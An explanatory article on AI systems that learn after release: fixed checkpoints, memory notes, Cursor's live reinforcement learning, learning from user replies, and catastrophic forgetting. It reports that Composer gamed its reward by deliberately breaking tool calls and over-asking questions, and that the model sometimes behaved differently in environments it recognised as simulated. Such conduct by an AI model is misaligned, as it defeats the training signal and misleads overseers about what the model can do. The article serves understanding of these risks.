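# AI systems that keep learning after release, and what would replace fixed model versions

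## Fixed releases and the ways a model can learn after release

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. For most of these models, a company trains the model, stops the training, tests the result, names it and serves it unchanged until a successor is ready. Other systems change while people use them. Some keep notes about a user and read them back weeks later, and a few retrain the model on what users did in the past few hours. Researchers call this continual learning. The narrower term deployment-time learning covers any lasting change in a system's behaviour that comes from its use, whether stored in the model or in its notes.

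### From training to a fixed release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the code that uses them. Training sets the weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model fills the gap more or less randomly. Training then slightly adjusts the weights so that "right" or "around" becomes more likely, and does the same over millions of other sentences. What the model learns from those sentences is held in the weights, and it keeps no copy of the sentences themselves.

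Anthropic's 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the rest of the sequence. Pretraining came first, on a mix of web text, private datasets and text generated by other models. Anthropic then post-trained the result to make it an assistant whose behaviour fits the company's written statement of values. During training, engineers saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Testers evaluated several of them, and the company based its final judgement of risk on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

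Most results in the card come from the final checkpoint. Participants in the human-run biology tests, however, generally used an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Anthropic considers that version representative, and it probably is, but even with a fixed release, testers don't always examine exactly the same model that users receive.

A fixed release is a checkpoint that a company has tested, named and put into service without further change to its weights. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID stands for one checkpoint, that it never updates the weights behind an ID, and that an improved version gets a new ID. The promise does not cover the software around the weights, such as the classifiers that screen for unsafe content or the rules for picking each word from the model's probabilities. Anthropic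 warns that changes to this software occasionally produce small differences in behaviour.

Model names in ChatGPT are less specific, so one name can cover several successive checkpoints. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company updated the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 without changing its name. In January of that year, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting its system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. In June 2025, it withdrew a new checkpoint of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Each checkpoint was still fixed while it was in service, and OpenAI could return to the older one when the newer one had problems.

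A model generation is the period in which one fixed release, or a family of them, is the current model. Developers tend to retire a model some time after replacing it. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, when GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models were already in service. Conversations started with GPT-5.1 continued with the newer models.

### How conversations reach the next model

A frozen model doesn't learn from conversations, but its successor may if the company trains on what people typed. The large developers reserve the right to do this for consumer accounts.

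OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Opting out covers only new conversations, and giving a thumbs up or thumbs down can still send the whole conversation into training. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business customers or from developers who reach the models through the API (the interface for other software). It can also train on saved memories, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT*, so a note that ChatGPT keeps about someone today could help set the weights of a later model.

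Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave consumer users a choice about whether the company could train future models on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree and for 30 days, as before, if they decline. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company can still train on conversations from users who decline if they have sent feedback on them or if its systems flag them for safety review. It may use the flagged conversations to train the models that enforce its usage rules. The July 2026 revision, described in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, kept the choice.

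When Google's Keep Activity setting is on, the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows the company to train generative models on a user's chats, and human reviewers read some of them and suggest better answers. When it is off, Google doesn't train on chats unless the user sends feedback, which includes up to 24 hours of earlier chats.

These policies permit training on users' conversations, but none of the three companies discloses how much a given release owes to its predecessor's conversations. OpenAI came closest in March 2026, when it wrote in its notes on GPT-5.3 Instant that the model directly reflected user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. That could mean OpenAI trained on ratings, or that staff read complaints and wrote new training examples. Either way, users influenced the next model slowly and indirectly, and the developer could filter the data, mix it with other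 material and test the outcome before anyone used it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) treats this separation between use and learning as the defining property of the current arrangement, in which a model never learns while it is talking to users.

### One correction in three systems

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function, and the assistant writes it with a date library that her team stopped using last year. When she points this out, the assistant rewrites the function with the team's current library. Systems differ in what they do with her correction after that.

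In *Context Scaling*, Qiu (2026) writes a model as P_θ(d | c), the probability that it makes decision d given the context c, where θ is the model's weights. The context is all of the model's input at that moment, including the conversation so far, any files it has opened and its standing instructions.

In a plain frozen model, the correction changes only the context c. The assistant gets the library right for the rest of the session because her sentence is still in c. When she closes the session, c is gone. The next morning she gets the same θ with an empty context, and very likely the same mistake. If her settings allow it, the exchange may go into the training data for a later release, along with many other people's exchanges, but she cannot count on that to fix the mistake.

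An agent with persistent memory writes the correction down. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, begins each session with a fresh context. But according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it writes itself notes from the user's corrections and preferences and loads them at the start of every conversation. The weights θ stay the same, but tomorrow's context c contains a line about the date library.

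That line reminds the agent but can't force it to comply. Anthropic describes such notes as context, not enforced configuration, and tells users who need to block an action to use separate code. Qiu distinguishes four ways information can fail to help a model, and all four could affect this note. The agent may be unable to reach the file, may have garbled the point when summarising it, or may leave the line out when selecting what to load. It may also load the line and still use the old library. If the team changes its mind again, though, deleting the line removes the lesson.

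In the third system, training software trains the model on the exchange, changing the weights from θ to θ′. From then on the model favours the new library even when nothing in c mentions it. *CLaaS* (2026), short for continual learning as a service, describes a working research system of this kind. It sits behind an ordinary chat API, stores records of what the agent did, and trains on them in the background, using each record more than once. On an adversarial task, weight updates carried over to later stages better than in-context learning did, and the agent forgot less. One task is weak evidence for a general claim, but it does show why developers find the approach attractive, since a lesson in the weights takes up no room in the context and does not depend on the agent finding the right note.

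The drawback is that nothing limits the update to dates, or to this team. If other customers use the same weights, some of them may still want the old library and find the assistant less likely to use it. The update is also harder to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a user can delete a document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one learnt pattern from a model's weights. The developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with o4-mini, but in a system that learns all the time, that also discards everything useful the model has learnt since.

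### Four ways in which such systems differ

A system that keeps a notebook and a model that retrains itself every hour both learn after release, so it helps to distinguish between kinds of learning. Much of the vocabulary for doing this comes from *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn on the job. It separates systems by whether people can read what the system has learnt, whether anything limits how much it can change in total, and whether many copies share what is learnt. Systems also differ in how often they update.

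| System | How often it changes | Where the lesson is | Limit on total change | Who gets the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed releases, with training on chats in between | Weeks to months | Weights of the next release | None built in, but the developer can test each release first | Everyone who uses the next release |
| Agent that keeps its own notes | During a session or soon after | Usually text | Size of the notes | Usually one user or project |
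| Continuous weight updating of a shared model | Minutes to days | Weights | None, unless the developer sets one | Everyone, from the next update on |

How often a company releases a new checkpoint matters mainly because testing takes time. A company that releases one every few months can spend weeks testing it, but a company that releases one every few hours, as the coding company Cursor has done, has to fit its tests into those hours or skip some of them.

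The line between text and weights is less clear than it looks in the table. Some systems store memories as activations, the numerical signals inside a model, which nobody can read like a note. Memories stored as text can also be hidden from users. ChatGPT now revises its memories from past conversations without being asked, and OpenAI concedes that users cannot see all of them, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*.

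*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* defines updating as unbounded when an agent can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that testers examined before release. Capping the size of each update does not prevent this. If each update can move the weights by at most a small distance ε, a thousand updates can move them by as much as 1,000ε. A limit on total change has to compare the current weights θₜ with the tested weights θ₀, not only with the weights before the latest update. Notes are limited by their length, but even one short line ("approve these requests without asking") can change behaviour considerably.

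How a system stores what it learns does not determine whether that learning is shared. A team can give all its agents one memory file, so that a mistaken note misleads every one of them, and a developer can train separate weights for each customer. The essay describes agents whose learning is unbounded, unreadable and shared as the most dangerous, and expresses the hope that companies will not release them to the general public.

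### What else users can teach a model

Learning a date library is harmless, but the same mechanisms can also change a model's norms, the regular patterns in what it treats as acceptable, such as when it refuses or how far it defers to a user. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Many of the people who push back when it refuses requests about security flaws are security professionals. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns that pushback usually comes from legitimate users, and it refuses less. This is norm drift, because nobody attacked the assistant or decided on the change. Capture by users happens when some users' signals, deliberate or not, set the norms for everyone else. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known early warning of it. Both problems would be easier to notice by comparison with a fixed version,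 but continuous updating removes that too. In her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan observes that many existing methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model. A test result describes the weights that were tested, so if the weights keep changing, someone has to work out how long the result stays true and what could replace the fixed version.

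## How user behaviour is turned into new weights

To train a system on its users' behaviour, the developer serves a checkpoint, records what people do with its output, converts the records into a score, adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, then tests the result and serves it. Researchers call the score a reward and this kind of training reinforcement learning (RL). With ordinary releases, each round of this loop takes months. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has cut it to hours for two of its models, Tab and Composer. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the editor Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), but Cursor published its accounts of both loops under the old name.

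### Tab: when to make a suggestion

Cursor Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts the next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a great deal of evidence about which suggestions people want.

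Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code so far doesn't contain enough information for any model to guess what comes next. One remedy is a separate filter. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small statistical model as its filter, with 11 inputs such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the filter's score fell below 15%. Cursor instead used a policy gradient method to train Tab itself to avoid producing bad suggestions.

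A policy is a model viewed as a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For Tab, the situation is the state of the code, and the action is to show a particular suggestion or none. The model acts with some randomness, and the method uses the reward for each action to adjust the weights, making well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with a simple reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

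0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

If the chance of acceptance, p, is 10%, showing a suggestion has an average reward of 0.075 − 0.225 = −0.15. Showing nothing has a reward of 0, so it is the better choice. At 40%, showing the suggestion is better because its average reward is 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15. The break-even point is 25%. Training doesn't give Tab the value of p, but it pushes Tab to behave as though it had estimated p and compared it with this threshold.

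Cursor chooses the threshold, and the model learns from users' behaviour which suggestions clear it. If the penalty for a rejection were −0.75, the break-even point would move to 50% and Tab would make fewer suggestions. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code.

The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want.

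### Why the data must come from the current model

The method depends on a result called the policy gradient theorem. Write π_θ(a | s) for the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in situation s, R(s, a) for the reward, and J(θ) for the average reward. Then

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ∇log π_θ(a | s) ].

The left side is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average reward fastest. The right side is an average over the situations that arise in use and the actions the model takes in them. Cursor can estimate that average from the suggestions Tab showed and what users did with them.

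The formula holds only if the actions come from the model with weights θ. Suppose Tab often offers to rename a variable, users reject the offers, and an update makes them rare. The old records are still full of rejected renamings and contain little about what the model does instead. A second update from those records would keep penalising a mistake the model has mostly stopped making. Researchers call data from the current model on-policy and data from any other model off-policy.

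To get fresh on-policy data, Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to users and observe how they respond. Jackson and colleagues report that rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 rounds a day if the process ran continuously.

### Composer and the five-hour cycle

Composer has a harder job than Tab because it is a coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) says the company added training on live use because a computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the agent is not. Even the simulated computer has to match a user's machine as closely as possible. Cursor's Federico Cassano said in *How Cursor Trained Composer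 on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment and then behaves differently than it does with real users.

In each cycle, software in the editor first translates what users do into signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from interactions with the current checkpoint and turns them into rewards. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, applies the changes, and runs the new checkpoint through tests that include CursorBench, its own coding benchmark. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint. Each cycle takes about five hours, which allows four or five new checkpoints a day.

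Cursor has not published the reward. Cassano declined to describe the reward used in simulated training, and told Sequoia Capital only that in live training the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output. The published results give some idea of what the live reward measures. In A/B tests, which compare outcomes between users given different versions, live training of Composer 1.5 made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users spend waiting, fell by 10.3%.

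These gains are useful for a product with heavy traffic, though Jackson and colleagues report no margins of error. They are weaker evidence that the code itself improved. A programmer may keep an edit because she hasn't noticed the bug in it. An agreeable answer can also prevent a complaint without solving her problem, so training on user reactions can reward sycophancy.

### How Composer gamed its reward

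In two cases described by Jackson and colleagues, Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

Composer often calls tools, for instance to read a file. Cursor's training software originally discarded any example with a broken tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

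In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. This was harder to fix because a question is the right response to an ambiguous request, so Cursor could not simply penalise questions. But nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many, and without a correction the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

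Both hacks follow from the same arithmetic as Tab's reward. Tab earns 0 for showing nothing, and its designers intend it to do so when a suggestion would probably earn less than 0. Composer found a similar way to avoid a negative reward, which its designers did not intend. Suppose success on a task earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call that removes the example from training earns 0, so any method that raises the average reward will favour it.

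Jackson and colleagues argue that real use makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the cheating. Real users complain when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for hacks that annoy people, but the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, which it did not in either of these cases. Users don't complain about hacks they like or don't notice. Live training also exposes customers to the failure while engineers are still looking for it.

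In simulated training, a model can find shortcuts that avoid the intended work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and reverse-engineered its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor found these shortcuts with automated monitoring agents. They used up computing time but did not harm any customer's project.

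### What live training cannot do alone

Cursor still does most of its training in simulation, even though real users provide such realistic data. Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov, of the infrastructure company Fireworks, told Sequoia Capital why.

A simulator can give the model the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. If 14 of 16 succeed, the training software can work out what went wrong in the other two. A real user makes a request once, so a bad outcome might mean that the model made a poor choice, that the task was very hard, or that the user was in a bad mood. Cursor therefore needs large batches of live data to detect any improvement amid the noise.

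Live training also wastes hardware. In simulation, Cursor keeps its processors busy by running the trainer and the simulated sessions at the same time, and accepts that some data come from weights a few steps old. Its live training is fully on-policy, using only data from the current weights, so processors sit idle while users generate the next batch. Strange experiments by the model also do more harm in live training, because they spoil a customer's work instead of wasting only computing time.

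Live training also cannot produce a good model from nothing. The model must already be good enough that people want to use it, or they won't provide any feedback. Cursor first trains the model in simulation to reason and call tools, then refines it with live training, which Dzhulgakov called the cherry on top.

Cassano said Cursor was working to shorten its cycle of a few hours but would eventually have to lengthen it again. At the time of the March post, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas an agent that works alone for most of a day gets feedback at the end. Jackson and colleagues expect such feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because the user judges a finished piece of work. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work, which would limit how much one customer's habits affect the versions others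 use.

Cursor also still uses the slower route, in which user interactions help train a numbered release, as conversations with a chatbot might. In July 2026 it introduced Grok 4.5, trained jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor reports that the training data included trillions of tokens recording how developers work with its agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* presents a later model as a numbered release too, with a model card that documents its benchmarks and safeguard tests. Cursor's *Composer*, the product page for the cheaper coding model, still listed the live-training work in early December and gave Composer 2.5 as the current version. That name had not changed since May, but Cursor could have served more than one checkpoint under it.

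### Learning from the user's next message

A reward reduces a whole interaction to one number, but the user's reply often contains much more, such as which part of an answer was wrong and what would have been better. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues train on the reply directly, without ratings or a separate reward (*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, 2026).

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she asked for YES or NO only. The conversation before the answer is x, the answer is y, and the complaint is o.

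The training software shows the same model the conversation again, this time with the complaint included as a message from the future. It doesn't ask for a new answer. It calculates how probable each token of the old answer would have been if the model had known about the complaint. "YES" is still a good start, but the words after it are now much less likely. For the i-th token, the learning signal is

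Aᵢ = log [ π_θ(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π_θ(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ],

where y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it. If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, to take invented numbers, the signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and the update makes that token less likely. If the probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the signal is about +0.12, and the update slightly reinforces it. The software then applies an ordinary policy gradient step, with Aᵢ in place of the reward. Afterwards, the model is more likely to give the short answer before anybody complains.

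This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's probabilities. Here the teacher and the student are the same model, and the teacher differs only in having the user's reply as input. The method is also partly protected against irrelevant replies. When a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, the signals were close to zero, because the question contains no information about the email.

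Cursor used a closely related method for Composer 2.5. If the model tried to call a tool that didn't exist, the training software inserted at that point in the session a hint listing the available tools, and trained the model towards what it would have done with the hint. Cursor wrote the hints for behaviour it wanted to change, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues used the user's own words as hints.

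The experiments used two training sets from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. One came from a curated subset that favours conversations with complaints, corrections and requests for revision, and the other was a random sample. Each had about 14,000 conversations and 50,000 user replies. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

| Test | Before training | After curated conversations | After random conversations |
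|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were modest, and the random conversations slightly reduced the maths and coding score. The trade-off was sharper for the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose AlpacaEval score rose from 37.9 to 46.1 while its maths and coding score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The useful information was in the users' replies to the logged answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers themselves, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9.

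Older OpenAI models had written the logged answers, so Qwen was learning from complaints about other models' mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that this off-policy data biases the calculation. The WildChat experiment was also a single round of training on old logs, with no deployed system learning as it went.

One study tested learning over time by using language models to play the users. Qwen3-4B adapted to a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers, and after 50 interactions a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When a simulated user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, the model's behaviour reversed too. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones. However, the model that played the user also judged the results, and real people are less consistent than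 a simulated user with a written profile.

The speed of that adaptation also creates the main safety problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the hidden reward of whoever is talking to the model. That person may want evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers, or may be trying to poison the training. The researchers warn that the method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". They suggest that developers could add principles to the prompt used to interpret the user's reply, but did not test this.

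### Recommenders that keep training

Companies that recommend videos and advertisements have trained models on users' live behaviour for years. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Like most models, it first trains on historical data, but it keeps training after deployment. Software matches each click or like with the information the system had when it made the recommendation, and sends the matched pair straight to the trainer. Because a person may buy something days after seeing it, the system stores the earlier information on disk until it can make the match.

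Monolith has two kinds of weights. Each user and each item has its own embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a shared neural network combines the embeddings into predictions. The trainer sends changed embeddings to the live system every few minutes, but sends the shared network's weights only once a day, when traffic is low. The live model's shared network can therefore be older than its embeddings, but this mismatch caused no noticeable loss of quality.

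The researchers tested how much more frequent updates help, using seven days of public advertising data: five for initial training and two to simulate live updates. They measured the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen ad that someone clicked above one that nobody clicked. This was about 79.4% without live updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with half-hourly updates. The five-hour schedule gave about two thirds of the gain from the half-hourly one. In a week-long test on a live advertising model, the daily improvement over ordinary training was much larger, between 14% and 18%.

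*Sona*, a newer recommender, learns more like a language model because it trains partly by predicting the next token. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a trainer that sends updated weights to the live service every 10 minutes. The median time from a user's action to a served model that has learned from it is 45 minutes. Several online updates run in parallel, one for the deployed model and the others for candidate versions under evaluation.

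This record shows that companies can run continuous training reliably at large scale, but it is weaker evidence on whether they should do the same with a general assistant. Liu and colleagues justify Monolith's speed on the grounds that a user's interests can change within minutes, while patterns in language barely change over centuries. Most of Monolith's fastest updates affect the numbers for one user or one item, whereas Composer's updates adjust weights that all its users share, and those weights control an agent that edits files and runs commands.

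### Continuous training or very frequent releases

All the live systems described here update their weights at intervals ranging from minutes to a day, but only the recommenders train continuously. Monolith's live weights always mix recent and older updates, so a tester who wanted a stable version would have to save a frozen copy.

Tab and Composer are better described as very frequent releases. Cursor keeps each checkpoint fixed while users generate data, then replaces it. On-policy training requires this pause because the data must come from the model that the next update will change. For Composer, the pause also leaves time for a test before each deployment, though a few hours may not be enough to test adequately. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues could be used for either frequent releases or continuous updates, but so far they have run it continuously only with simulated users.

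Cursor therefore still uses fixed versions, but each lasts only about five hours. Small drops in quality can add up over many cycles unless the tests also compare each checkpoint with much older ones.

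## How new learning overwrites trained behaviour

A model's abilities and habits share the same weights, so an update that improves one can damage another. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on something new destroys much of what a network learnt earlier. Developers soon notice if a coding model gets worse at coding, but they can more easily miss a small drop in how often a model refuses dangerous requests, particularly when the update had nothing to do with refusals.

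### Two tasks that share a weight

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. In task A the inputs are (1, 0) and the right output is 1. In task B the inputs are (1, 1) and the right output is 3.

Training on task A sets w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0, because w₂ has no effect when x₂ is 0. The network then outputs 1 on task B, which is 2 too low. Raising either weight would help equally, so gradient descent, the standard training method, raises both by 1. The weights are now (2, 1), and the network gives the correct output of 3 on task B, but its output on task A has risen from 1 to 2. Training on task B didn't take the error on task A into account, so nothing kept w₁ at 1.

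The weights (1, 2) would have solved both tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that large networks usually have such solutions, because many settings of the weights perform equally well on any one task. But it is hard to find one while training only on task B.

Freezing both weights would protect task A but make task B impossible to learn. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (being able to learn new ones). Sometimes no compromise exists. For example, if task B required an output of 2 for the inputs (1, 0), no weights could satisfy both tasks. The same conflict arises when a model learns to refuse a request and later trains on examples of fulfilling it.

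### The main remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-weight network, training on both tasks at once leads to (1, 2). Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the amount of stored data must grow with the number of tasks. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of these methods for language models, add that keeping old examples raises privacy problems. These problems matter for a system that learns from conversations, because its old examples are things that people typed.

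A second approach needs no old examples, only a record of which weights mattered. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains on task B with the loss

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)².

Here L_B is the ordinary error on task B, θᵢ is the i-th weight, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after task A. Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that weight, based on how steeply the error on task A rises when the weight changes. λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, which is stiffer for weights that are more important to task A.

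In the two-weight network, F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0, because task A does not use w₂. The penalty therefore applies only to changes in w₁, and training ends at (1, 2). Equal penalties on both weights would make the network wrong on both tasks. With λ = 4 and squared error as the loss, training would stop at (1.5, 0.5), giving 1.5 on task A and 2 on task B.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that learnt to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Penalising changes to all weights equally limited forgetting but left too little capacity for new learning, while EWC limited forgetting and still let the network learn new tasks. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1 out of 10 because the agent never played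 more than one game well at a time. With EWC, agents learnt several games. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on digit tasks and slightly slows new learning.

Developers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. A common kind, the low-rank adapter (LoRA), takes little computing power to train. If each task has its own adapter, learning a new task cannot overwrite an old one. But the system then has to store more and more adapters and choose the right one for each request, and training one adapter doesn't help with tasks that use another. If a developer trains a single adapter on one task after another, the adapter can forget earlier tasks, just as the full network does.

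The remaining remedy is distillation, usually with an earlier version of the model as the teacher. It needs no old examples, but both the teacher and the student have to run during training.

### Why some training forgets less

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, using dozens of training settings for maths, science questions and tool use. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning left results on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while imitation often lowered them considerably.

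The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers had moved from the original model's. The researchers measured this as

E_x[ KL(π₀ ‖ π) ],

where π₀ is the original model, π is the updated one, and x is a prompt from the new task. KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently two models spread their probabilities over possible answers. It is 0 if they behave identically. In a small image-recognition network, this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models it accounted for 71%.

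Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it can only reinforce answers the model already sometimes produces, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. In the small network, the researchers could calculate the closest perfect solution. A network that learnt that solution by imitation forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, so distance from the original model seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

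This is a good sign for Cursor's live training of Composer, which uses only the current model's output. But *RL's Razor* measured single rounds of training, and small changes can add up over many rounds.

Self-distillation has the same advantage and does not need a reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the method that Kleine Buening and colleagues applied to users' complaints, but replaces the complaint with a worked example. Qwen2.5-7B was trained this way on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, and kept the earlier skills. With ordinary imitation, each skill declined as soon as training on the next began.

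Self-distillation also taught the model facts about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It answered 89% of direct questions entirely correctly, compared with 80% after imitation. On questions that depended on the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after imitation.

The method used about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and took about four times as long. With a 3-billion-parameter model it did worse than imitation, because a model that small learns too little from the example to be a good teacher. Models trained with the method still lost some earlier ability, and it worked poorly for large changes, such as getting a model that answers directly to write out its reasoning first.

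Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a related method learnt a coding task with less damage to other abilities than GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. In its simplified model of reasoning, self-distillation preserves the paths an AI system used to solve earlier problems, whereas imitation overwrites any old path that conflicts with the teacher's.

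### A model that writes its own training data

A model can also help design its own updates. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built a system called SEAL in which the model writes the material it trains on, called a self-edit.

In the main experiment, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", a list of the passage's implications. Training software fine-tunes an adapter on the list, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The model writes several self-edits for each passage, and the best one becomes an example of how to write them. Over many passages, the model gets better at writing self-edits it can learn from.

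Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update. Training on the passage raised this only to 33.5%. Training on implications the model wrote from the passage raised it to 39.7%, or to 47.0% after the model had been trained to write them. Using implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

Zweiger and colleagues then applied self-edits for one passage after another. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell but never collapsed. The training didn't reward the model for remembering them, so a reward that did might reduce the forgetting. Testing each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, which is slow for training that needs thousands of tests. The method also needs questions with known answers for each passage, which ordinary conversations don't provide.

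Self-edits could include much more than notes. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself to do better at a task, including rewriting the software around the model. But both that study and SEAL limited the model to choosing training data and settings such as the learning rate. A developer can at least read the data before the model trains on it, which is harder with millions of reward signals from users.

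### Different kinds of change need different methods

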